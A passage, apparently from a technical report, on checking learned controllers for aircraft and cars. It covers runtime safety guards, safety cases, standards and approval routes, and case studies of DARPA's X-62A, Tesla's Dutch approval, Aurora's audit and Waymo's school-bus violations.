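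F-16 fighters carry a guard of this type, which rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground. The complex controller it overrides is usually a human pilot, who may be unconscious from the g-forces. Google's cooling plants used a slower version that could switch to ordinary rules.

A *shield* removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Suppose the simplified balloon must keep at least 20 per cent charge until sunrise, its electronics use 3 per cent an hour and each descent uses 4 per cent. With ten hours left, it needs 50 per cent to reach sunrise with 20 per cent remaining. At 55 per cent, the shield allows one descent, which leaves 51. It then blocks "down" until sunrise, but the policy can still choose to go up or stay. Loon's overnight battery limit had much the same purpose.

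A *control barrier function* restricts the policy gradually as it approaches a limit. Let h be an aircraft's height above the lowest permitted altitude. The guard allows only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −γh

If γ is 0.1 per second, the aircraft may descend at up to 50 m/s when it is 500 metres above the limit, 10 m/s when it is 100 metres above and 1 m/s when it is 10 metres above. It can approach the limit but never cross it. This rule assumes that the aircraft can change its vertical speed instantly. A real jet needs time to pull out of a dive, so its guard has to calculate further ahead.

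### Learned agents in an F-16

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to be flown by experimental software. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used it to test learned policies, which it calls agents, in dogfights, where each aircraft tries to get behind the other at close range. The programme began in simulation with the AlphaDogfight Trials, which *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes as a way to reduce the risk of the later flights.

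*A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) reports that an agent then controlled the real aircraft in several flights against simulated opponents. According to DARPA, the programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and went on to dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour.

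The agents probably sent commands to the aircraft's own control system instead of moving the control surfaces directly. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulated X-62A that works this way. A network trained by reinforcement learning sets the engine power, roll rate and load factor (how many g the aircraft pulls), and the control system carries out these commands.

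Safety pilots sat in the aircraft and could switch the agent off, but DARPA says they never needed to during the dogfights. Restrictions on the flights can also prevent many accidents. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) lists restrictions for a planned test of a neural controller flying in formation. A human pilot flies to and from the test range, the minimum altitude rules out hitting the ground, the weather must be clear, and the team simulates every scenario beforehand.

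The published results show that learned agents can fly a real fighter through demanding manoeuvres under supervision, though DARPA did not say who won the dogfights. The results provide little evidence about how often the agents would fail. Even if all 21 flights had gone without an override, the true override rate could still be as high as 13 per cent. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the test programme, so the flights were not repeated trials of one system.

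*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that one team trained a new type of network and had it flying the X-62A within six months. It adds that the X-62A does not use real-world combat sensors or face uncooperative opponents. The flights therefore tested the agents' flying much more than their ability to cope with poor information.

In September 2024, a separate team tested a barrier-function guard on the same aircraft. As Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, explain, the guard repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, from the aircraft's present state. The smallest margin on that simulated path shows how close the aircraft is to being unable to recover safely. The guard then mixes two commands:

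command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

Well inside the limits, λ is 0 and the pilot has full control. λ reaches 1 at the limits, where the backup has full control. For example, if the pilot commands 1 g in a dive while the backup commands 5 g, the aircraft pulls 2 g when λ is 0.25.

In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the guard kept the aircraft within limits on g-forces, altitude and location, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. Deliberate attempts are much better evidence than the same number of ordinary flights. But the results may not carry over fully to a network that changes its commands faster than a human pilot can.

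### A braking guard with a faulty sensor

A guard's guarantee depends on its measurements. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, towards a stationary obstacle. Its guard takes 0.5 seconds to apply the brakes, which then slow the car by 6 m/s every second. The car needs

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 m

to stop. The guard brakes when the measured distance falls to 43.3 metres, whatever the policy is doing. If all these numbers are right, the car stops in time.

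Now suppose the sensor overstates distance by 10 per cent. When it reads 43.3 metres, the obstacle is only 39.4 metres away. The car travels 10 metres before the brakes take effect, which leaves 29.4 metres, and it hits the obstacle at

√(20² − 2 × 6 × 29.4) ≈ 6.9 m/s

or about 25 km/h. The calculation behind the guard was correct, but one of its assumptions was false. A wet road can do more damage than the sensor. If the brakes manage only 4 m/s² and the sensor is perfect, the car hits at 11.5 m/s.

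Engineers can allow for both problems by triggering the brakes at a measured distance of 66 metres. But no margin helps if the sensor misses the obstacle completely. The policy and the guard may then fail together, especially if they use the same camera. Loon's no-fly guard and its network similarly used the same wind forecasts.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

Some guards are meant to detect situations that the policy's training did not prepare it for. They may measure how far the current input is from the training data, how confident the network is, or how much several networks disagree. The cooling system in the two commercial buildings used disagreement between networks to reject uncertain actions.

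Every detector can err by rejecting familiar inputs or by accepting unfamiliar ones, and lowering one error rate usually raises the other. In 2018 Liang, Li and Srikant tested detectors on an image classifier, setting the alarm threshold so that each detector accepted 95 per cent of familiar images. At that setting, an earlier method also accepted 34.7 per cent of the unfamiliar images, and theirs accepted 4.3 per cent.

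That is a large improvement, but it would not be good enough for a car. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour. If the detector wrongly rejects 5 per cent of familiar pictures, it raises 1,800 false alarms an hour. If one picture in 100,000 is truly unfamiliar, only about one alarm in 5,000 is genuine. Requiring several alarms in a row helps less than it seems, because consecutive pictures are nearly identical and tend to produce the same error. A less sensitive threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more unfamiliar pictures.

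An unfamiliar picture is also not necessarily dangerous. A new advertisement on a bus may look unlike anything in the training data without changing how the car should drive. Conversely, the policy that learned to brake when a dashboard lamp came on would fail in ordinary traffic. NVIDIA is exploring models that predict how a scene will develop, so that a car can respond to anomalies that threaten safety and ignore the rest. Those predictions will have errors too, and a validator would need to know the error rates for the roads and weather where the car will drive.

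### Choosing between two driving systems

In NVIDIA's design for cars, a conventional driving system and a learned one each propose a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates both and chooses one in real time. A PwC consultant said at a conference covered by 日経ビジネス電子版 Special that combining rule-based safety constraints with end-to-end models is the mainstream approach in development.

Two systems can be much safer than one, but only if the arbitration layer chooses well. Suppose each system proposes a dangerous path in 1 of every 1,000 difficult situations, independently of the other. Both then fail together only once in a million situations. Exactly one fails in about 2 of every 1,000, and the arbitration layer must choose the other's path. If it chooses wrongly in a tenth of those cases, the car takes a dangerous path about once in 5,000 situations, which is five times better than either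 system alone but much worse than one in a million.

Failures with a shared cause reduce the benefit further. If glare blinds the cameras and makes both systems fail in 1 of every 1,000 difficult situations, the car will fail at least that often, however well the arbitration layer chooses between their paths. A validator should therefore check which sensors the two systems share, and also how the layer chooses. An engineer can inspect a fixed test, such as whether a path leaves the road, but a trained network that scores the paths needs the same validation as the policy.

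### False alarms and systems that cannot stop

A guard can also cause accidents by acting when it shouldn't. At 20 m/s, a driver who follows two seconds behind another car leaves a gap of 40 metres. The braking guard needs 43.3 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle, so if it treated the car ahead as stationary, it would brake in normal traffic. The driver behind might not brake in time to avoid a collision.

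The guard can allow for the other car's motion. If the car ahead is also moving at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s², it needs at least 25 metres to stop, so the following car needs a gap of only 43.3 − 25 = 18.3 metres. This removes most false alarms, but the guard must also measure the other car's speed correctly and assume how hard it can brake. The written rule that Jain and colleagues tested often changed the car's path when the simulator did not confirm the stated danger. Operators may switch off guards that interfere this often.

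A guard also needs a safe condition to put the system in. A car can usually stop, though stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous. An aircraft has to keep flying, and a legged robot in mid-stride will fall if its motors freeze. In a large tokamak, suddenly losing the plasma can damage the machine.

In such systems the backup must itself be a capable controller, and the guard can allow only states from which the backup can recover. This restriction may remove the benefit of the learned policy. If a network can hold a plasma shape that the conventional controllers can't, a guard that relies on those controllers has to block that shape. Engineers can give up that performance, or build a stronger backup that is harder to verify. They can also run without a guard for a period and limit the possible damage, as the team in Lausanne did with its short experiments.

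### How far a guard replaces an explanation

For some dangers, a guard makes it unnecessary to explain the policy. If the guard measures the distance to an obstacle independently and can always stop the car in time, engineers don't need to know whether a misleading cue, a rare feature or a fault in training made the policy ignore the obstacle. They do have to explain and test the guard, but a stopping-distance formula is far easier to explain and test than a network with 2 billion parameters.

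The validator still needs to know how often the guard acts. Suppose the guard fails once in 1,000 times that the policy needs it. If the policy needs it once every 10,000 miles, both will fail together about once every 10 million miles, but if the policy needs it every 100 miles, that will happen about every 100,000 miles. Without this rate, which is missing for Loon's balloons, nobody can tell how much of a good safety record is due to the guard.

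A guard can also hide a fault, as emergency braking did in Motional's cyclist test. Engineers should therefore record and investigate every intervention, and the methods for looking inside a policy can help them find the cause.

The guard does not protect against dangers that nobody specified, or against a policy that drives badly while staying within every limit. In a car that relies on cameras, the guard's distance measurement may come from a trained network. The validator then has to determine when that network is wrong, even if the guard's formula is simple.

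## Making the case to a regulator or auditor

Simulations, road trials, explanations and guards each provide evidence about part of a controller's behaviour. To win approval, the developer has to combine that evidence into a *safety case*, which is an argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An outsider must be able to check this argument.

### A short safety case for lane keeping

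Suppose a learned policy keeps a car in its lane on motorways in daylight. A simple guard measures the distance to the lane markings and steers the car back if the policy lets it drift. The developer claims that the car will leave its lane uncorrected at most once in 10 million km, and supports this with four smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
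| The controller runs only within its operating limits | The car refused all 3,000 attempts to switch it on outside them | The attempts covered every limit, alone and in combination | Roadworks have moved the lanes and the car's map is out of date |
| The policy drifts out of its lane at most once in 100,000 km | 300,000 km on 40 motorways without a drift | With no failures in n trials, the rate is at most about 3/n | Engineers have changed the policy since |
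| The guard misses at most 1 drift in 100 | Engineers forced 300 drifts on a test track, and the guard corrected them all | The same 3/n rule | Low sun blinds the camera that the policy and the guard share |
| These claims stay true in service | Cars report every guard intervention, and engineers repeat the tests after each update | More frequent interventions would show that the policy has got worse | A drift that the guard misses produces no report |

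The main claim comes from multiplying two of these rates. One drift occurs per 100,000 km and 1 in 100 drifts is missed, so one drift goes uncorrected per 10 million km.

The multiplication is valid only if the guard is as reliable in real drifts as it was on the track. Suppose low sun causes 5 per cent of real drifts and the guard misses all of those. It then misses about 6 per cent of drifts overall, and the car leaves its lane uncorrected once every 1.7 million km, six times as often as claimed. The track results were accurate, but they didn't reveal this problem because none of the tests were run facing a low sun.

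Safety engineers call a doubt like this a *defeater*. The developer could answer it by repeating the tests in low sun, giving the guard a different sensor, or not running the controller when the sun is low and ahead. A reviewer should be suspicious of a safety case that lists no defeaters, because the developer probably hasn't looked for any.

None of the four claims requires anyone to explain the policy, but an explanation could still reveal a defeater. For example, if an engineer discovered that the policy mostly follows the car in front, 300,000 km of driving in traffic would be poor evidence of how it drives on an empty road.

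### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the established safety standard for vehicle electronics, deals with faults such as a broken wire or a programming error. It doesn't cover a camera that has no fault but is blinded by the sun. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Engineers have to look for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. This includes the risk from hazardous situations nobody has identified yet, which they can estimate only indirectly, by searching widely and seeing how often they still find something new.

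ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this approach to trained components. It covers requirements for the model, the data used to train and test it, and monitoring in service. For the lane-keeping policy, the developer would have to state the range of sun angles it must handle and show that the training and test images cover that range.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the whole safety case. It lists many topics, including machine learning, that the developer must address or justify leaving out. It sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular test, but it requires an independent assessment. It also requires measurements that would reveal a false claim, such as the number of guard interventions per 100,000 km.

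None of the three makes explaining the network's behaviour a separate requirement. ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as something that can support the argument, but a developer may rely on other evidence instead. That is reasonable for hazards that engineers can list and test, but less satisfactory for unidentified hazards, which an explanation may help to reveal.

### Routes to approval in late 2026

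These standards are largely voluntary. The law determines whom the developer must convince, and whether this happens before or after the system goes into use.

| Route | Decision before use | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, for vehicles that drive themselves | A national authority audits the manufacturer's safety management, reviews its documents and tests the vehicle | In force since 2022, at first only for small production runs |
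| UN regulations, which the EU, Britain and Japan apply | A national authority tests the system against set requirements | In force for automated lane keeping (No 157) and supervised assistance (No 171); a general rule on automated driving passed its UN working party in January 2026 |
| US federal law | None for driving software; manufacturers certify their own vehicles | NHTSA, the federal regulator, investigates and can order recalls |
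| California | Permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public use, plus a separate permit to carry passengers | In force; since July 2026 police can send a manufacturer notice of a driverless car's traffic violations |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government authorises a vehicle as able to drive itself safely and legally | The government plans full operation from the second half of 2027, with passenger pilots earlier |
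| EASA's guidance on machine learning in aviation | EASA certifies the aircraft under existing aviation law and uses the guidance to assess learned components | Consultation on extending it to reinforcement learning ended in August 2026 |

The American route depends on finding problems after release. *Zoox published its safety maths weeks after a fleet recall* (Popa, 2026) reports that the robotaxi company Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles and, three weeks later, published its argument that they drive more safely than people. Under the EU regulation, an authority would have reviewed that argument before approving the vehicle. California also decides in advance whether to permit automated vehicles, and it can withdraw a permit, as it did with the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023. But its permits don't cover systems that need a supervising driver.

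Britain's test is the most demanding as written. A self-driving vehicle must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. Being safer than the average driver would not be enough, because that average includes drunk and distracted drivers. EASA's guidance comes closest to requiring explanations, with objectives for explaining a system to the people who develop and operate it.

Eriksson starts from three forms of opacity that the researcher Jenna Burrell described in 2016: companies keep their systems secret, most people lack the skills to read them, and machine learning works on a scale that doesn't match human reasoning. He adds a fourth, the opacity of behaviour on an open road, and reads the EU regulation's operating limits, whole-vehicle scenario tests and surveillance after sale as a response to it.

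Eriksson objects mainly to the surveillance, because if authorities are still learning how a vehicle behaves after they approve it, everyone who shares the road with it is taking part in the test. Regulators also monitor new medicines after sale, since rarer side effects appear only then, but patients can refuse a medicine, while cyclists can't choose which cars to ride beside. The comparison with an experiment also suggests that a regulator should state before approval which results would lead it to withdraw that approval, just as a medical trial has rules for stopping early.

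### Tesla's exemption in the Netherlands

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road, with or without their hands on the wheel. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved it for use in the Netherlands. Because the driver remains responsible, the system comes under UN Regulation No 171 rather than the EU rules Eriksson analysed, but RDW's approach was similar to the one he describes.

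The system didn't meet all of the UN requirements. In *ADAS L2 developments* (2026), Gouweleeuw and Mostert of RDW explain why an end-to-end policy may not be able to. Engineers sometimes can't practically hold such a policy to specific limits. For example, they can write a fixed delay before a lane change into a conventional controller, but a trained network has no single number that sets this delay. Traditional tests also don't suit end-to-end policies well, because they depend on repeatable behaviour.

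Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858 allows exemptions for new technology that conflicts with existing rules. The manufacturer must state why the technology conflicts with the rules, describe how it will keep the vehicle at least as safe as the rules would, and supply test results that prove this. Under Article 39, Tesla therefore had to explain why its system conflicted with the rules, but not how the network chose its actions.

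In the process Gouweleeuw and Mostert describe, the authority audits the company's safety management, assesses the safety concept and the simulation tools, and tests the vehicle on tracks and public roads. After approval, it monitors the system in service and assesses how each software update affects the exemptions.

According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the authority carried out more than 1,000 test runs and spent over 3,000 hours testing during an 18-month period, in conditions that included busy cities and extreme weather. It also compared data from 1.8 million km that test vehicles had driven in Europe with FSD Supervised to data from recent Teslas without it. RDW's own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

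That distance is too short to compare crash rates. At the average American rate, cars would be in about four crashes over 1.8 million km, so a system that halved the rate would be hard to distinguish from one that had no effect. Tesla instead used substitute measures, which The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts*, a summary of a Reuters investigation, lists as horn use, indicator use and hard braking. Researchers told Reuters that some of these are poor measures of crash risk. A count of hard braking, for example, can miss a serious fault, because a car that fails to notice a pedestrian doesn't brake hard.

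The comparison also mixed the effect of the software with the effect of the driver. Tesla's professional engineers drove the cars with the system, while ordinary owners drove the others. An engineer testing a car expects mistakes and is probably quicker to correct them than an owner who has used the system for months. Tesla warned in the small print that the results were not causal estimates.

### The objections and the replies

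The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, sent RDW nine questions within a week of the approval (*Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, 2026). ETSC asked for evidence that the system prevents crashes that the EU's compulsory automatic braking and lane-keeping aids don't already prevent. It also asked how well the car detects that a driver isn't ready to take over, whether RDW had tested the system at night and in other countries, and how RDW had assessed drivers' growing reliance on the system over weeks and months.

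ETSC's concerns came partly from investigations in the United States. NHTSA was investigating traffic violations, such as running red lights, and whether the system fails to detect when glare or something else impairs its cameras, or fails to warn the driver. Separately, US accident investigators had found in March 2026 that drivers' overreliance on assisted driving contributed to two fatal crashes.

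RDW had said when it announced the approval that the European and American versions use different software and can't be compared directly. This is a fair answer about red lights, since a fault in one version may be missing from the other, but a weaker one about overreliance, because drivers can come to trust either version too much. On glare, RDW lists extreme weather among its test conditions but doesn't mention low sun or darkness.

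RDW also relied on the system's monitoring of the driver. In April it said this made the system safer than other driver assistance systems, and in June it said this made it at least as safe. The June claim is still enough for Article 39, which requires only equivalent safety. But neither statement answers ETSC's question about preventing additional crashes, and RDW has not published the evidence. It says it can't always release details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla asked for the safety file to remain sealed.

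In June RDW added that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km on Dutch roads with the system "without any relevant incidents", a term it didn't define. At the average American rate of about one death per 146 million km, drivers would also be expected to cause no deaths over this distance. The cars averaged about 600 km each, too little to show what happens after owners have used the system for months.

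RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of annually, and can investigate or impose measures if the reports reveal a problem. This partly answers ETSC's question about monitoring, but RDW doesn't say in its explanation how many incidents, or what kind, would lead it to suspend the approval.

The News International also describes emails in which Tesla pressed RDW to start testing quickly and disputed a €365,000 bill for five months' work. RDW then proposed a less thorough review. RDW says it assesses all manufacturers objectively and independently. The emails don't show that its tests were inadequate, but they make the sealed file a bigger problem, because outsiders can't check what the review left out.

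ETSC objected to the procedure too. EU-wide approval depends on a vote by national experts in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, which meets in private. If the Commission then authorises the system, Article 40 requires it to start adapting the general rules. ETSC argued in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) that a vote on one product would therefore settle policy for all such systems, and asked for public discussion first. Gouweleeuw and Mostert also expect a public discussion, but after the approval. ETSC (2024) had already raised concerns about the procedure when the committee was due to vote on other hands-free systems.

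### No EU decision by early December

Other countries could recognise the Dutch approval without waiting for the vote, and their officials reached different conclusions from similar information. Dagens PS's *Därför kan Teslas FSD dröja i Europa* reports that a Danish official was impressed by how the system handled Copenhagen's rush hour, while a Finnish official doubted that hands-free driving at 80 km/h on icy roads was sensible. Denmark recognised the approval on 10 June, although the Danish motorists' association had found a serious error in the system's behaviour (ETSC, 2026). Finland later recognised it too.

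Much of the opposition concerned a setting that let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50 per cent. Sweden's Transport Administration wanted the EU to refuse approval unless Tesla removed it. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November RDW approved a reduction to 10 per cent. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) adds that the setting now resets to zero whenever the car starts, that drivers must hold the wheel when driving above 130 km/h, and that inattentive drivers are warned earlier. After Germany's transport ministry objected to the name Full Self-Driving, Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

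Authorities can verify these restrictions without understanding the network. A tester can check the speed cap in an afternoon. But the restrictions don't resolve the doubts about ice or glare. Only long use will show whether earlier warnings prevent overreliance.

The EU had still not decided whether to approve Tesla's self-driving system at the beginning of December 2026. The committee discussed the system in June and October without voting, and Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that its next meeting had moved to 15 December. The agenda allows a vote but doesn't guarantee one. Jakobi cites a letter in which the Commission says everyone involved still considers technical changes necessary.

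EU approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) calculates that the 12 countries already allowing the system have 28.6 per cent. Adding Germany, which supports EU approval, would raise this to 47.1 per cent, and adding France as well would raise it to 62.4 per cent. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* says France won't authorise the system as it stands, but Tesla Mag says the French government has announced no position. If the EU rejects the system, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months, along with every national approval based on it.

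### An audit of Aurora's safety case

Aurora operates driverless trucks in the United States, where no federal authority has to approve its safety case. In early 2026 it hired Edge Case, a safety engineering company, to review the case. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) organises the company's safety work under headings that include driving proficiently, failing safely, improving continuously and operating with resilience. These sections cover topics such as operating limits, fault detection and cybersecurity.

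The audit took three months. Edge Case examined the structure of the whole safety case and checked a sample of claims that it chose itself. It compared them with UL 4600, ISO 26262, federal guidance and other industry practice. It found the safety case "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained".

This finding is about the quality of the argument. It doesn't give a crash rate or show that the trucks are safer than human drivers. Edge Case goes further in its announcement, where it presents the result as a sign that the system is ready for American highways and says that hard facts support Aurora's claims. The audit could confirm such support only for the claims it sampled, and the announcement doesn't include how many there were.

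The size of the sample affects how likely an audit is to find weak claims. Suppose a safety case contains 1,000 claims and 20 of them lack adequate evidence. An auditor who checks 50 at random has a 36 per cent chance of finding none of the 20. Checking 150 reduces that chance to about 4 per cent. An experienced auditor can do better by choosing the claims on which safety most depends, but an outsider would need to see which claims were chosen to judge whether the auditor had done so. The announcement also mentions no defects that Edge Case found or that Aurora corrected, although a three-month review of a large safety case would normally find some.

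Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case disclosed this in its announcement and said that he doesn't help select projects or review or influence reports. The trade article *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case* repeats the disclosure. Even if Urmson didn't influence the audit, the auditors could have been reluctant to report a serious failing at a company led by one of their own directors.

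Edge Case also has a commercial interest in good relations with developers. Help Net Security's *Edge Case launches Guardian, an AI platform for tracking risk* (2026) describes software that Edge Case sells to help developers maintain their safety cases, with six customer agreements at its launch in September. Neither this interest nor the board seat shows that the finding was wrong. RDW also billed the company it was assessing, but it is a public authority and could have refused approval, whereas Edge Case could only report its opinion to its client.

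Aurora could make the audit more convincing by publishing the full report, including the claims sampled and any unresolved doubts. For the next audit, it could let someone outside Aurora appoint a company that shares no directors with Aurora.

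## Watching the policy in service, updating it and investigating failures

An approval or audit applies to the system the examiners saw. Afterwards the developer changes the software, the roads and weather change, and the hardware wears, so someone has to keep checking that the evidence still applies. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses after a software update in 2025. Public records describe how the company found and corrected a fault, and they show that the violations continued.

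### Releasing a policy in stages

Engineers can limit the harm from a bad policy by extending its use only as its record grows:

1. They run the new policy in *shadow*: it receives live sensor data and picks actions, but the old controller still steers, and engineers compare the two.
2. They let it control a few vehicles in the easiest part of its operating limits.
3. They track early-warning measures, such as guard interventions or requests for remote help per 1,000 km.
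4. They add vehicles or harder conditions only after a set distance, and withdraw the policy if a measure crosses a threshold chosen in advance.
5. They keep the previous version ready to reinstall, and test that it still works with the current hardware and maps.

The new policy's mistakes have no effect during shadow running, which makes it safe but hides errors that build up. For example, a new policy might drift 1 cm further from the middle of the lane at every step if it were driving, but the old controller keeps the car centred, so the log contains only 1 cm disagreements.

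A threshold for withdrawing an update must cover enough driving to detect a change in the failure rate. Suppose a lane-keeping policy drifts out of its lane once per 100,000 km, and an update triples that rate. A team that withdraws the update after four drifts in the first 100,000 km has only a 35 per cent chance of catching the change. With a limit of seven drifts in 300,000 km, the chance is 79 per cent, and the team would wrongly withdraw an update that is as good as the old policy about 3 per cent of the time. Fifty cars each driving 200 km a day would cover that distance in a month.

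Tracking events that happen more often than the harm itself reveals problems sooner, provided the events are related to that harm. Waymo reports that its school-bus fault caused no crashes, so tracking crashes would not have revealed it.

An operator's own monitoring also has gaps. A car that misreads a bus's lights may record nothing unusual about the drive. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office, senators asked NHTSA whether Tesla's automatic reporting misses crashes when a car has no connection or the crash damages its transmitter. Outside observers can fill some gaps. The Austin school district had cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, so it could count violations without Waymo's data.

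### When the world changes

A policy can perform worse without any change to its weights. Balloon policies did worse in winds they had not trained in, and a car's map goes out of date when roadworks move the lanes. Hardware also wears. The braking guard described earlier needed 43.3 metres to stop a car from 20 m/s, but it would need 50 metres if worn brakes slowed the car at only 5 m/s² instead of 6.

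Some changes affect a whole fleet at once. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that when a power failure put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked other cars. Millions of miles driven with working traffic lights were little help in predicting this.

Other changes are seasonal. Few school buses run in July, so a new software version could drive many miles in summer and rarely encounter one. Waymo's faulty release was dated 20 August, around when Austin's schools reopened. A validator should therefore note which conditions each piece of evidence depends on, and repeat the test when one of them changes. Detectors of unfamiliar input can help, though they raise many false alarms.

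### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Retraining can change every weight in a network, so a retrained policy is a new policy. Evidence about the old policy counts for the new one only where the developer can argue that it still applies.

*Regression tests* are a fixed set of situations that every new version must pass, usually including all the failures found so far. They are good at catching old faults that return, but they can't reveal a new kind of failure. They also lose value if engineers keep adjusting the policy until it passes, because it may then handle those exact situations well and similar ones badly.

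In *paired replay*, engineers feed the same logged events to the old and new versions of a policy and compare their actions. If the versions differ at only 200 moments in a million kilometres, engineers can inspect all 200. But once the new version acts differently, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened, so engineers need a simulator from that point. The logs also contain only situations that the old policy got into.

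A statistical method gives old distance partial weight. If neither version has had a serious failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the new version's failure rate becomes

3 / (n + w m)

where n is the distance driven with the new version, m the distance with the old one, and w a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the old version drove 100 million km and the new one has driven 2 million. With w = 0, the bound is 1.5 failures per million km. With w = 0.1 it is 0.25, and with w = 0.5 it is 0.06. The result depends almost entirely on w, which is a judgement about how similar the two versions are. Engineers can lower w when the two records disagree, but with rare failures they may see no disagreement until the first accident.

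Engineers may also try to carry over evidence only for situations that an update shouldn't affect, but Waymo's update shows that these situations can be difficult to identify.

### Eight weeks from the first event to the correction, and more violations

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes features meant to keep the company's cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do, and Waymo deployed it widely in mid-September. Some cars that had stopped or slowed for a school bus then wrongly calculated that they were in its way, and drove on while its lights were still flashing. The features had caused no known problems of this kind before the August release.

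The first event Waymo attributes to this fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. The same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped, then drove around the front of a bus near students getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the media. It opened an investigation on 17 October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), and judged earlier incidents likely because Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week.

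Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating an increase in such events. On 30 October a Waymo committee decided to issue a correction outside the normal release schedule, and the company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. By then eight weeks had passed since the first known event, and Waymo's vehicles had driven about 16 million miles in that time, based on NHTSA's figure.

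On 20 November the Austin school district complained of five violations since 5 November, when Waymo told it that the updates were in place. Some cars didn't have the updates until 17 November, so these violations don't prove that the updates failed. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists later violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which are clearer evidence of failure.

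On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The recall only recorded the update that Waymo had already installed, though news reports sometimes treat it as a second repair. The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, and the same number came up at the Senate hearing in February. SlashGear reports that Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said at the hearing that the company was evaluating every event and had already made many changes. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) describes another violation on 25 March.

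On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the correction was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the correction was complete. This doesn't show that violations became more frequent, because the period after the correction is probably much longer than the one before it. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate a rate.

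The Austin school district had documented 19 violations by 20 November and another five by mid-January. Allowing for three weeks of holidays, the rate fell from about 1.5 per school week to 0.9. Even if the correction had done nothing, the chance of five or fewer violations in the second period would have been about one in four. The "material improvement" that Waymo claimed in January may have been real, but these counts are not enough to confirm it.

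Waymo told Reuters in November that it had received no citations since March. Even without the summer, that period includes about 20 school weeks, in which Austin alone would have recorded about 18 violations at the winter rate. If the claim is accurate, either something improved substantially after March or Waymo's cars were meeting fewer buses. The previous November's correction alone cannot explain an improvement that came so late.

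### One failure with several causes

Waymo's recall report linked only 12 citations to the fault, but Austin had issued its 20th by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Other violations may have happened too early for the August release to have caused them. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counts Atlanta's six cases from May, months before that release.

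The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, found a different sequence of events on 12 January. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

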